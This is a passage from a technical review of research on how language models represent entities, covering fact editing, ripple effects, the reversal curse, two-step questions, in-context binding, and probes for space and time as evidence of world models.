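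Text before the name affects k, but much less than the name does. Park and colleagues changed either the entity or the preceding words and measured how far k moved. In the part of k that varies most between entities, the squared distance was 18.1 when they changed the entity and 2.8 when they changed the preceding words. This is further evidence that the early MLP layers receive a fairly stable signal for the entity, and it explains why an edit made with one sentence usually carries over to others.

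Editing methods have become much better at protecting facts about other entities. Park and colleagues tested SUIT against two earlier methods, AlphaEdit and MEMIT (from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*), by making 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The edits came from CounterFact, a benchmark of invented changes to facts. SUIT and AlphaEdit both made the model give the new answer at least 97% of the time. After SUIT's edits, the model still gave its original answer to 74% of the questions whose answers should not have changed, compared with 31% after AlphaEdit's and 28% after MEMIT's. But SUIT's figure fell to 19.5% after 5,000 edits.

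Park and colleagues trace much of this difference to components of k that are similar for all entities. On questions whose answers should not have changed, these components accounted for 68% of MEMIT's effect on the first edited layer's output and 81% of AlphaEdit's, but 2% of SUIT's. Some side effects of the earlier methods therefore came from editing something most names share, so they are not evidence that the facts themselves were connected.

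### Ripple effects

When a fact changes, some other facts should change with it. Cohen and colleagues (2023) call these ripple effects and built the RippleEdits benchmark to measure them. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The benchmark covers both facts that should follow from an edit and facts that it should leave unchanged.

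Park and colleagues ran it with 100 edits to facts about well-known entities. The examples in the table assume an invented edit that makes Ben the sibling of Ada, who founded a company called Acme:

| Criterion | Example question | Expected answer | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Ben's sibling? | Ada | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Ada's sibling? | Ben's profession | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
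| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of Acme's founder? | Ben | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the sibling of Ada, using her full name? | Ben | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | Who is Ada's other sibling? | the same as before | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | Where was Ada born? | the same as before | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

Relation specificity comes closest of these to testing fan-out, because it concerns other attributes of the same entity. With the two better methods, the model answered only 50–60% of these questions correctly. SUIT protected other entities much better than AlphaEdit did, but it protected the edited entity's other attributes slightly worse. This would be expected if the edit adds one vector to a representation from which many attributes are read, and the vector affects how some of them are read. But the comparison includes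 no score for the unedited model, which may have gotten some of the same questions wrong.

The subject aliasing scores also fit a shared representation, since an edit made under one name carried over to the entity's other names. This is similar to the entity cells that responded to both "FBI" and its full form. However, scores of exactly 0 or 1 on 100 edits are unusual and might mean that some criteria had few usable questions.

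Logical generalisation is a poor test of a shared vector because the edit changes what the model adds at Ada's name, while the answer to "Who is Ben's sibling?" should come from Ben's vector. As with reversed questions, low scores here are mainly evidence against the map picture and are compatible with a separate file for each entity.

Qin and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why some facts change together and others don't. They take the gradient of the model's loss on the edited fact, which is the direction in the weights that most affects how well the model predicts it, and compare it with the gradient for a related fact. Suppose g₁ and g₂ are the two gradients. A small step of size η that improves the first fact changes the loss on the second by about

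−η(g₁ · g₂)

A gradient step that improves one fact also improves a second if the gradients for the two facts point in similar directions, and leaves the second unchanged if they are perpendicular. Qin and colleagues found that the cosine similarity of these gradients correlated strongly with how well edits spread to related facts, across several models and editing methods. The similarity was low where edits failed to spread as they should, such as to negated statements or to the same fact in another language.

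This explanation concerns shared weights, not a shared vector. Two questions about France can read the same vector at "France" through different attention heads, so their gradients may agree in the early layers and differ in the later ones. The measure therefore helps predict whether an edit will spread, but it doesn't show whether the running model uses one state for both answers.

### What a failed edit shows

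Low ripple scores can result from a poor editing method, so they don't establish that a model stores each fact separately. The results in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* show that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. A failed edit may be equally weak evidence of how the model stores it.

The RippleEdits scores also support this caution. All three methods edited the same facts, but their scores ranged from 0.256 to 0.497 on the first compositional test and from 0.220 to 0.597 on relation specificity. These differences must come from the methods, not from how the model stored its facts before the edit. The design of standard methods also discourages ripple effects. They optimise the new vector to produce one answer, with no reward for changing related facts, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit penalise the vector for changing how the model continues a phrase such as "Chrome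 is a".

Cohen and colleagues also found that stating the new fact in the prompt gave better results than weight-editing methods. Models can therefore work out some consequences of a changed fact that weight edits don't produce. The comparison isn't an entirely fair test of the idea that attributes are read from a shared vector, because a model can reason from a fact in the prompt without altering its stored representation of the entity.

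This reply cannot account for everything, because better methods raised the score for logical generalisation by only 0.07, and all three scored zero on the second compositional test. A failure that persists across methods is more likely to come from the model or from something the methods share. One possible cause is where they make their changes. In Llama 3 8B, they edit layers 4 to 8 of 32, counting from zero, using the neuron activity at the end of the entity's name. The question "Who is the sibling of Acme's founder?" doesn't contain Ada's name, so the model has to work out that the founder is Ada. If it does so only after layer 8, the edited layers have already run, and the model will answer from what it learned about Ada in training.

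## Reversed questions, two-step questions and facts stated in the text

A model that keeps a full record of Tom Cruise should be able to name his mother and say whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is. It should also find the record when a question only describes him, and add to it when a text states something new about him. But models often fail when a question is reversed or only describes the person, and they handle newly stated facts without adding them to the vector at the name they have just read. Each of these results could mean that the model has no shared record, or only that this kind of question can't reach it.

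### Why a stored fact does not run backwards

Suppose a training text says "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer". A model that reads from left to right learns from this sentence to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" when "Tom Cruise" comes earlier. The reversed question requires it to predict "Tom Cruise" from "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the sentence does not directly train that prediction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, suggest that the training step may change the representation of Cruise to include information about his mother. The step need not change the representation of his mother, because it only improves the prediction at hand.

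The associative memory described in the section on training shows the same thing in a formula. Let k be the code for the question about Cruise's mother and a the code for the answer, each of length 1. The network stores the fact as W = akᵀ, and multiplying W by k gives a. Multiplying it by a instead gives

Wa = (k · a)a

which is close to zero if the two codes are nearly perpendicular. To get back from the answer to the question, the network would need the transpose, since Wᵀa = k. The weights therefore contain the link in both directions, but an MLP layer multiplies only by W.

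### The reversal curse

Berglund and colleagues tested this with invented facts, so that no model could have met them before. They fine-tuned GPT-3, in versions with up to 175 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In one set of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another set of 30 the description did. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The largest model then answered questions in both orders:

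| Order in the training sentences | Correct, question in the same order | Correct, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because reproducing a whole description exactly is harder than reproducing a name. In the other direction, where the facts put the name first and the model had to supply it, the right name was no more probable than a random name from the training data, at every size of GPT-3. Berglund and colleagues also included a third set of facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed. Neither this nor a dataset more than ten times as large made a difference.

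They then asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, so this result is less direct evidence than the one with invented facts. GPT-4 might also have declined some questions about private individuals, but the first Llama models, which were not trained to refuse, showed the same gap.

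A model might fail on reversed questions because it has not learned that "father of" and "son of" are inverses. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated this possibility from the effect of word order. They trained small models from scratch on invented groups of relatives and friends. For some groups, the models saw only that A is the father of B and were then asked who the son of A is. This question uses the inverse relation but still goes from A to B, as the training sentence did. Under good training conditions, the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy dropped substantially when the questions also reversed the order of the names. A diffusion model, which does not have to write from left to right, showed no such drop.

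The success on "son of A" is evidence for a shared record, because the model learned the fact under one relation and used it to answer a question about another. It had seen both relations together for other people, which it presumably needed to connect them. But with 200,000 training groups, the same score fell below 5%, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to interference between the many names the model had to memorise.

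### Attempts to remove the failure

Early remedies supplied the missing direction during training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names kept intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*). *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%.

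Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied why training models to fill in blanks helps. For a left-to-right model, they put a copy of the sentence with a gap in it before the complete sentence, so that the model sometimes had to recover the earlier name from the later one. On the invented celebrities, ordinary training gave a reversal accuracy close to zero. With fill-in-the-blank training, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 45.0%, and BERT, which sees the whole sentence at once, reached 86.4%. When the researchers never blanked out the earlier name, both scores fell to 0%. The model apparently has to be trained to predict the earlier name from the later one before it can answer in that direction.

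Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether a model that answers in both directions stores one fact or two. They compared the activity of its MLP layers at the point where it produces an answer, and found that the activity for a fact was far from the activity for its reverse. In the left-to-right model, a linear probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts, based on the difference in activity within each pair. They take these results as evidence for two separate entries. But the model produces a different word in each direction, so its activity at that point would differ even if both answers came from a common store. The probe is better evidence, though they note that it rules out only a linear connection.

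In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), Ma, Huang and colleagues tried to get a model to answer reversed questions without training it on the reversed facts. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples and added sentences that give no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The model answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly with these sentences, and almost none without them.

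For a one-layer model, they prove that such sentences can create the reverse link, because training favours weights whose singular values (the channel strengths introduced with the linear maps) have a small sum. A single couple is enough to show the idea, with simpler numbers than in their proof. The training data fix the weight from "Alice" to "Bob", say at 1. Let x be the weight from "Bob" to "Alice", which the data leave open. If there are no other weights, the singular values add up to

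1 + x

for any x of zero or more. This is smallest when x is 0, so the reverse link stays empty. Now suppose the added sentences give each name a weight of 2 to itself. For x below 4, the sum becomes

√(17 − 2x + x²)

which is smallest when x is 1. A reverse link as strong as the forward one is now the cheapest solution.

In the real model this worked much less reliably. Accuracy was nearly 100% with one-token names but 10% with three-token names. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help. The model learned to copy names instead, and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob.

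### One person, two codes

The dependence on name length fits an explanation in Wang and Sun's *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025). They first trained ordinary transformers on facts about entities that had no names, only an embedding each. The training data contained both directions of every fact for some entities and only one direction for the rest. The models learned to supply the missing direction, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98 (it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second). When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, accuracy on the missing direction was 0.0%, whatever the depth of the network.

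Two causes have been proposed for failures on reversed questions. The first is that the model forms separate representations of a person as subject and as answer. When the person is the subject of a sentence, the representation forms in the lower layers, at the end of the name. When the person is the answer, it forms in the upper layers, at the position from which the model will write the name. The second is that ordinary training doesn't force these representations to match, so a fact attached to one may not be available from the other. A model with one embedding per entity would use the same representation in both cases.

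The other cause is overlap between names. If two people's names produce similar MLP activity, a training step that changes one person's vector also changes the other's. Weight edits about Chrome spill over to other browsers in the same way, but in ordinary training the spillover happens at every step.

To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts the vector of the next entity instead of its name, which makes the two codes agree. It learned to reverse facts. Its performance fell as more entities shared a first or last name, and in deeper versions approached zero when 20 entities shared each name. A special layer that gives each name its own code recovered much of the loss, but did not help an ordinary transformer. Both causes therefore matter in these small models, and the two codes have to agree before the layer helps. The design works only because the researchers knew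 in advance where each entity's vector would be.

### Bilinear structure

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, looked for an internal structure that would work in both directions. A linear relational embedding turns a subject's vector into an answer. A bilinear structure instead gives a score to a pair. If s and o are the vectors for two people and M is the matrix for one relation, then

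score = sᵀMo

is high when the relation holds between them. Because sᵀMo equals oᵀMᵀs, the transposed matrix gives the inverse relation. If M scores husbands, Mᵀ scores wives. Multiplying two matrices gives a combined relation, so that "husband" and "mother" together give "father".

Kim and colleagues trained models with 206 million parameters on 1,000 invented families of ten. For half of the families, they left out every statement of who someone's father or mother is. These facts could still be inferred from other statements, such as that B has a son called C. All 27 models learned the training data perfectly. With little weight decay, none inferred the missing facts reliably. With more weight decay, some models inferred them almost perfectly and others still failed, and the random seed could determine which.

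They then compared one model that failed with one that succeeded. In the successful model, a bilinear probe on layers 6 to 9 identified the right relative more than 95% of the time, compared with one in three for guessing within the family. Linear relational embeddings and fixed shifts did no better than guessing on average. Transposing and multiplying the matrices gave the results the algebra predicts. The model that failed had none of this structure. Editing a marriage changed the related facts only in models with the structure.

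This may be relevant to relations that linear maps handle badly, such as people's fathers. A large model could conceivably identify parents by comparing pairs of people, which a map from a single vector would miss. There is no evidence yet that large models do this, and Kim and colleagues say it is an open question whether large pretrained models contain bilinear structure. Their data also favour bilinear structure, because every family is complete, consistent and built from the same eight relations.

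Researchers have so far shown these remedies mostly on small models or small sets of invented facts. In large models, the reversal curse may be hard to see for well-known facts, because training text states many of them in both orders. Berglund and colleagues expect it to persist for people who appear less often in that text.

The reversal curse is evidence against the claim that a model has one representation of Tom Cruise that it uses wherever he comes up. On Wang and Sun's account, it has at least two, one for when the text mentions him and one for when the model is about to name him. The curse does not show that the record at "Tom Cruise" is fragmented, since a question that starts from Cruise can still use whatever that record holds.

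### Two-step questions

The question "What is the capital of the country where the Colosseum is?" does not contain the word "Italy". A model that answers it without writing out intermediate steps has to work out the country internally and then find its capital. Researchers call the unnamed entity, here Italy, the bridge entity.

The difficulty may come from timing, as with the question about the sibling of Acme's founder in the previous section. "Italy" appears inside the network only after several layers have processed "Colosseum". By then, the layers that would normally add Italy's capital may already have run.

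According to *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), two papers from 2024 found that ordinary models can nevertheless do this to some extent. One is by Yang and colleagues. The other, *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues), traces where each step takes place. Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions from the database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They removed questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for example if it still said "Yoko Ono" without the words "the performer of". They then compared questions that a model got right with those it got wrong despite knowing both separate facts.

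To find Lennon inside the network, they took the vector at "Imagine" from each layer and put it into a second prompt of names followed by short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector contained information about him. Unlike the logit lens, this method lets the model process the vector further, so it can detect an entity even when its name does not yet score highly as a next word.

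| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity found, questions answered correctly | Average first layer | Bridge entity found, questions answered wrongly | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 |
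| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 |

Biran and colleagues found that when LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last position of the prompt in layer 16.9 on average, about nine layers after the bridge entity. We would expect this order if the model uses Lennon to find Ono.

The title refers to the paper's explanation for the wrong answers, that the model identifies the bridge entity too late. The table supports this only moderately. The bridge entity came later in the wrong answers for four of the six models, and in LLaMA 2 7B the difference was tiny. Models also found the bridge entity nearly as often when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. So in many cases the model had identified the bridge entity, such as Lennon, in time but did not use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this study and later work for the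 same pattern, in which the upper layers often leave a correct bridge entity unused.

A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer and put it back into an earlier layer at the same position, so that it went through the layers in between again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper limit on what the method could repair in practice, because it counts a question as fixed if any pair of layers works, and a network with 32 layers has hundreds of pairs. Even so, the result shows that many of the failures don't come from missing knowledge.

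The last step of a two-step question also differs from ordinary recall. Geva and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and GPT-J, attention layers write the answer to a simple factual question more often than MLP layers do. For two-step questions answered correctly, Biran and colleagues found that MLP layers write the answer more often in all six models they tested. In LLaMA 2 13B, an MLP layer ranked the answer first in 68.5% of cases, compared with 28.8% for an attention layer. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that late MLP layers often look up Lennon's wife from his identity, instead of an attention head reading her name from a vector that already contains it.

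### Two-step questions in newer models

Papers from 2026 still describe silent two-step recall as a weak point. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a persistent gap between knowing two facts and combining them, which varies in size between subjects and test settings. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* trains models to carry out intermediate steps internally. This improved accuracy on two-step questions by more than 20% over other methods without written reasoning when the fine-tuning data contained all the necessary facts, and by 7% on a second version of the task. The trained models were about as accurate as a model that writes out its reasoning.

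Writing the reasoning out removes the timing problem. Once the model has written "Italy", the word passes through every layer like any other token, so the model can build the usual entity representation and read the capital from it.

Late retrieval may not be the only reason models struggle with two-step questions. In a later part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested models on ones that need no stored facts. Each prompt has seven short sentences. They give the birth years of three people, match each of them with a different person born in the same year, and end with a question about the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing is right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text brought accuracy most of the way back to chance. Every fact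 was in the prompt, so late retrieval from the weights can't explain the failure. These models had apparently learned little about using the result of one lookup as the start of another.

Large commercial models may do better. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the previous section worked because Claude had identified the unnamed animal and was using it. This shows that a recent model can take the two-step route, but not how often it succeeds that way.

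On the whole, these failures are evidence that the shared representation has limited reach. The facts about Lennon are in the weights, and the model retrieves them when a prompt names him. The failures also show that a vector can identify Lennon without containing those facts. Building a vector that contains them all seems to depend on the early and middle layers processing his name, or a substitute for it that is available early enough.

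### Facts stated in the text

Suppose a prompt contains the text "Alice lives in Peru. Bob lives in France." followed by the question "Where does Alice live?" The vector at the first "Alice" can't contain "Peru", which comes later, so the model has to link her to Peru in some other way.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models attach matching tags to the two parts of a pair. In their account, roughly,

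vector at the first name = information about "Alice" + name tag 1

vector at the first country = information about "Peru" + country tag 1

and the same for Bob and France with tag 2. To find where Alice lives, the model looks for the country whose tag matches hers. If a researcher exchanged the two name tags and left everything else alone, the model should answer that Alice lives in France. The tag at "Alice" contains nothing about Peru. It only marks her as one particular entry, which a later word can then refer to.

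Feng and Steinhardt estimated the tags by averaging over texts with three pairs, and studied them in Pythia and LLaMA models. Random vectors did not work as tags. Vectors on the line between two working tags, or beyond them, often did, so the tags seem to lie in a continuous region of the vector space. Models reliably told apart tags that were far from each other, but confused tags that were close. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads compare the tags. This would fit how attention works, because each attention score is a product of a vector at one position and a vector at another.

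A pair of matching tags can work in either direction, unlike a fact in the weights. A later token can attend to both "Alice" and "Peru" in the text, so the model can start from either. Berglund and colleagues found that models easily answer reversed questions when the prompt contains the fact. Zhu and colleagues tested this with names that had never occurred in training. They told the model that A is the father of B, then had it complete "B is the son of". With enough varied training text, the models were right 95% of the time, but models that had seen each fact in only one wording scored 13.5%.

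Tags become less reliable as a text introduces more people. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters retrieve the right partner in ten kinds of task. Earlier work had suggested that models go by position, so that a question about the third person leads to the third pair. The study found that this works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a list, but that the signal becomes vague in the middle, and models make up for it with two other mechanisms. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in Peru, and the question is "Who lives in Peru?" Models can use the word "Peru" to find the name paired with it (the lexical mechanism), or follow a pointer that leads to the name "Alice" itself (the reflexive mechanism). The study found a mixture of all three mechanisms across its models.

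The need for several mechanisms suggests that the model keeps pieces of information where it read them and combines them when a question requires it. If it kept one up-to-date record for each person in a text, it would have no obvious reason to be vaguer about people in the middle. *Slot Machines*, the entity-tracking study mentioned in the background section, also found information about one entity at the tokens of the next, which is hard to reconcile with a separate record at each name.

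### Later mentions of the same name

The restriction applies only to words that come after the name. If the text mentions Alice again, attention heads can carry "Peru" from the first sentence into the vector at the second "Alice". The two mentions may then have quite different vectors. The name in the question "Where does Alice live?" is also a later mention, so the model could gather Alice's country at that token and read it from there, much as it reads a fact learned in training. Alternatively, the last position could use the tags to find the country directly.

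Preceding text can change an entity's vector, as Niwa and colleagues showed in experiments with years. But in Hernandez and colleagues' test with false statements, the last mention of England usually still led to "London", not "Oslo". A later mention can thus combine what the model learned in training with what the text has just said, and the text doesn't necessarily override the training.

Any network that reads from left to right and does not revise earlier positions would have this limit, so it is not evidence against a shared record of facts learned in training. The vector at a name can hold only information from training and from the text up to that point. In "Alice lives in Peru. She is a dentist. Her brother is called Tom.", the three facts first appear at three different positions, all after her name. To answer several questions about Alice from one vector, the model has to build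 that vector at a later token.

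## Whether one representation with many readers is a world model

Researchers who disagree about whether language models have world models often mean different things by the term. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in two ways. Its introduction describes world models as internal representations of an environment's dynamics, which an agent can use to simulate and predict what will happen. Its experiments use a weaker standard, a structured representation of where objects are in space. A vector that holds France's capital and currency might meet a similarly weak standard. To meet the stronger one, it would also have to help the model work out what follows when something about France changes.

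Definitions also differ in the evidence they accept. Some concern what is inside the network, while others concern only how it behaves.

### A definition based on internal state

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, take the internal approach. They leave simulation and the effects of actions for later work, and require only that a network represent the current state of the world in a nontrivial way. Their definition has five parts, which for the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" would be:

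| Part | In the case of Miles Davis |
|---|---|
| World | Davis and the facts about him |
| Input | The text of the prompt, which people write by observing the world |
| Internal state | The vector at "Davis" in a middle layer |
| Output | The scores for the next word |
| Model, M | A simplified description of the world, such as his instrument, birthplace and occupation |

There are two ways to reach M. One function, φ, goes there directly from the world, as someone compiling an encyclopedia would. The other goes through the network, where the early layers f₁ turn the text into the internal state and a function g reads M from that state. The state contains a world model if the two agree:

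g(f₁(text)) = φ(world)

Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise any state would qualify as a world model, because g could be a second network that does all the computation itself.

A linear map or probe can serve as g for Davis. The equation then holds approximately for instruments and capitals but fails for fathers and CEOs, so M can include only the attributes that simple maps can read. Li and colleagues accept an approximate match because few networks compute anything perfectly.

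Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could get M straight from the input. Entity vectors mostly pass this test, because linear maps work much better on the enriched vector than on the name's embedding. One-token names need more care, because if the input is a list with one slot per word in the vocabulary, a linear function can assign "Paris" to the slot for "France". A fair comparison would fit one function on the input and another on the entity vector, using some countries, and test both on other countries.

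A world model M is "emergent" only if no simple function could compute it from the output. After "Miles Davis plays the", the output is essentially the instrument, so an M containing only the instrument would not be emergent. His birthplace is a better candidate, because the output does not have to reveal it. An entity vector therefore meets this condition only if it holds attributes other than the one needed to complete the prompt.

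The "causal" condition requires the network to use M, which Li and colleagues illustrate with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers fixed the neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the network wrote positive text. The neuron controlled the sentiment of the output but did not determine every character. The France swap and the edits based on linear maps are tests of the same kind. Li and colleagues note that in a transformer, several layers may read and write the same state, so an effective edit may have to change the state at more than one layer.

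Finally, a "local" world model works only for part of the world. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a narrow domain. It represented the state that resulted from those actions, but there was no evidence that this representation mattered for other kinds of text. They speculate that a local model is the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

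For entities, the local region would contain prompts that name a well-known person or place before asking about it. Reversed questions would mostly fall outside it, as would many questions that only describe the entity. Within these limits, the evidence in earlier sections fits the definition reasonably well, but the definition is weak, as Li and colleagues say.

### Testing a model by its behaviour

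Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test for a world model without looking inside the network. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, which they call distinction.

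A model can predict legal next steps without tracking the state that determines them. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, in which players fill the whole board. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of states. Its errors would appear only in continuations long enough to fill a column.

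They then trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with random variations in how long each street takes, and a third from random walks:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
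| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on the last two measures. The first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys, but it rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. This also affected how it handled detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The model trained on random walks still completed about half of its journeys when they replaced 75% of its turns.

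The results in the probe column are a reason for caution in work on entities. A linear probe could read the current intersection from these models more than 90% of the time, but the models' continuations did not follow a consistent map.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test a model on new tasks by fine-tuning it on small datasets whose answers depend only on the state of the world, then checking whether its answers for new inputs also depend on that state. A transformer with 109 million parameters predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

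They also tested transformers on the board game Othello. After learning to predict moves, a transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same answer to move sequences that lead to the same board, and 0.62 for giving different answers when the boards differ. An untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training had therefore not made the model more likely to use the board in new tasks. Instead, the trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. They seem to have kept mainly the distinctions that matter for predicting the next move.

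These were small models trained on one kind of sequence, so the results may not carry over to what a large language model has learned about France, though the tests can be adapted.

### The same tests for entities

For entities, two names for the same person lead to the same state. A model with one state for Mark Twain should answer every factual question the same way for "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens". The test should compare only factual answers, because texts that use the two names may differ in style. France and Germany have different states, but many questions have the same answer for both, since both are in Europe and use the euro. A test with questions only about continents and currencies would not detect a model that had merged them, so the test also needs questions about capitals.

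The evidence is partial and points both ways. In Qwen2.5-7B, abbreviations, misspellings and names in other scripts often activated the same entity cell, and in Llama 3 8B an edit made under one name carried over to others. Both are successes at compressing different names for an entity into one representation. However, the vector for the actor Barry Sobel produced words that fit a rabbi called Henry Sobel, which looks like a failure to distinguish the two men. A full test would use many pairs of names and score the model's answers, without relying on the researchers' choice of layer or probe.

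### The case for literal pieces of a world model

The strongest evidence that entity vectors contain parts of a world model comes from places and dates, because these have a structure that a list of words lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people, works and news events through Llama 2 models. They took the vector at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict its latitude and longitude, or its date. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in position or date that the probe explains for names it has not seen:

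| Names | Number | R², Llama 2 7B | R², Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, much as enrichment would predict. More flexible probes did little better. Asking for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, so the model represented the location without being asked for it.

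Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that the map they found could be in the probe rather than the model. If the vector encoded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from the training labels to add 46 degrees of latitude for France and 36 for Japan, which would put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the training data and measured what share of other places the probe put closer to a place's true position than it put the place itself. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out, where guessing would give 50%. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents location.

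They also found single neurons that respond to location or date. In Llama 2 7B, setting one such neuron to different values changed the decade to which the model dated a song, a film and a book. They conclude that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model", but acknowledge that these do not amount to a model of causes and change.

### What the place and time probes read

Two papers from 2026 ask how much of this result needs a language model at all. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors on the short strings of letters in each name. These alone explained 61% of the variation for world places and 46% for US places, since spelling often reveals a region. The 70-billion-parameter model's score of 0.91 then covers

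(0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61) = 77%

of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For New York City, the letters reached 0.33, and the models' scores of 0.22 and 0.36 are no clear improvement. The names there often include boroughs and numbers. So the world map survives this check, but the claim of a city map doesn't.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compares language models with static word vectors, which record only how words co-occur in text. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name explained roughly half of the variation in places' coordinates and in years of death. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles did better, with an R² of 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Llama 2 7B reached about 0.9 for coordinates and 0.82 for year of death.

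Most of the difference between the averaged word vectors and Llama came from sorting places into the right countries and people into the right centuries. Always guessing the average position in a place's country gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predictions correlated at only 0.36 with latitude and 0.24 with longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, no method did better than guessing their average position. This supports the worry that the probes rely mostly on country membership. But Llama's typical error was still only 758 km, against 2,448 km for the static vectors for articles.

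The results do not show that the vectors lack a map, however, because statistics about words can contain one. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between the things they name:

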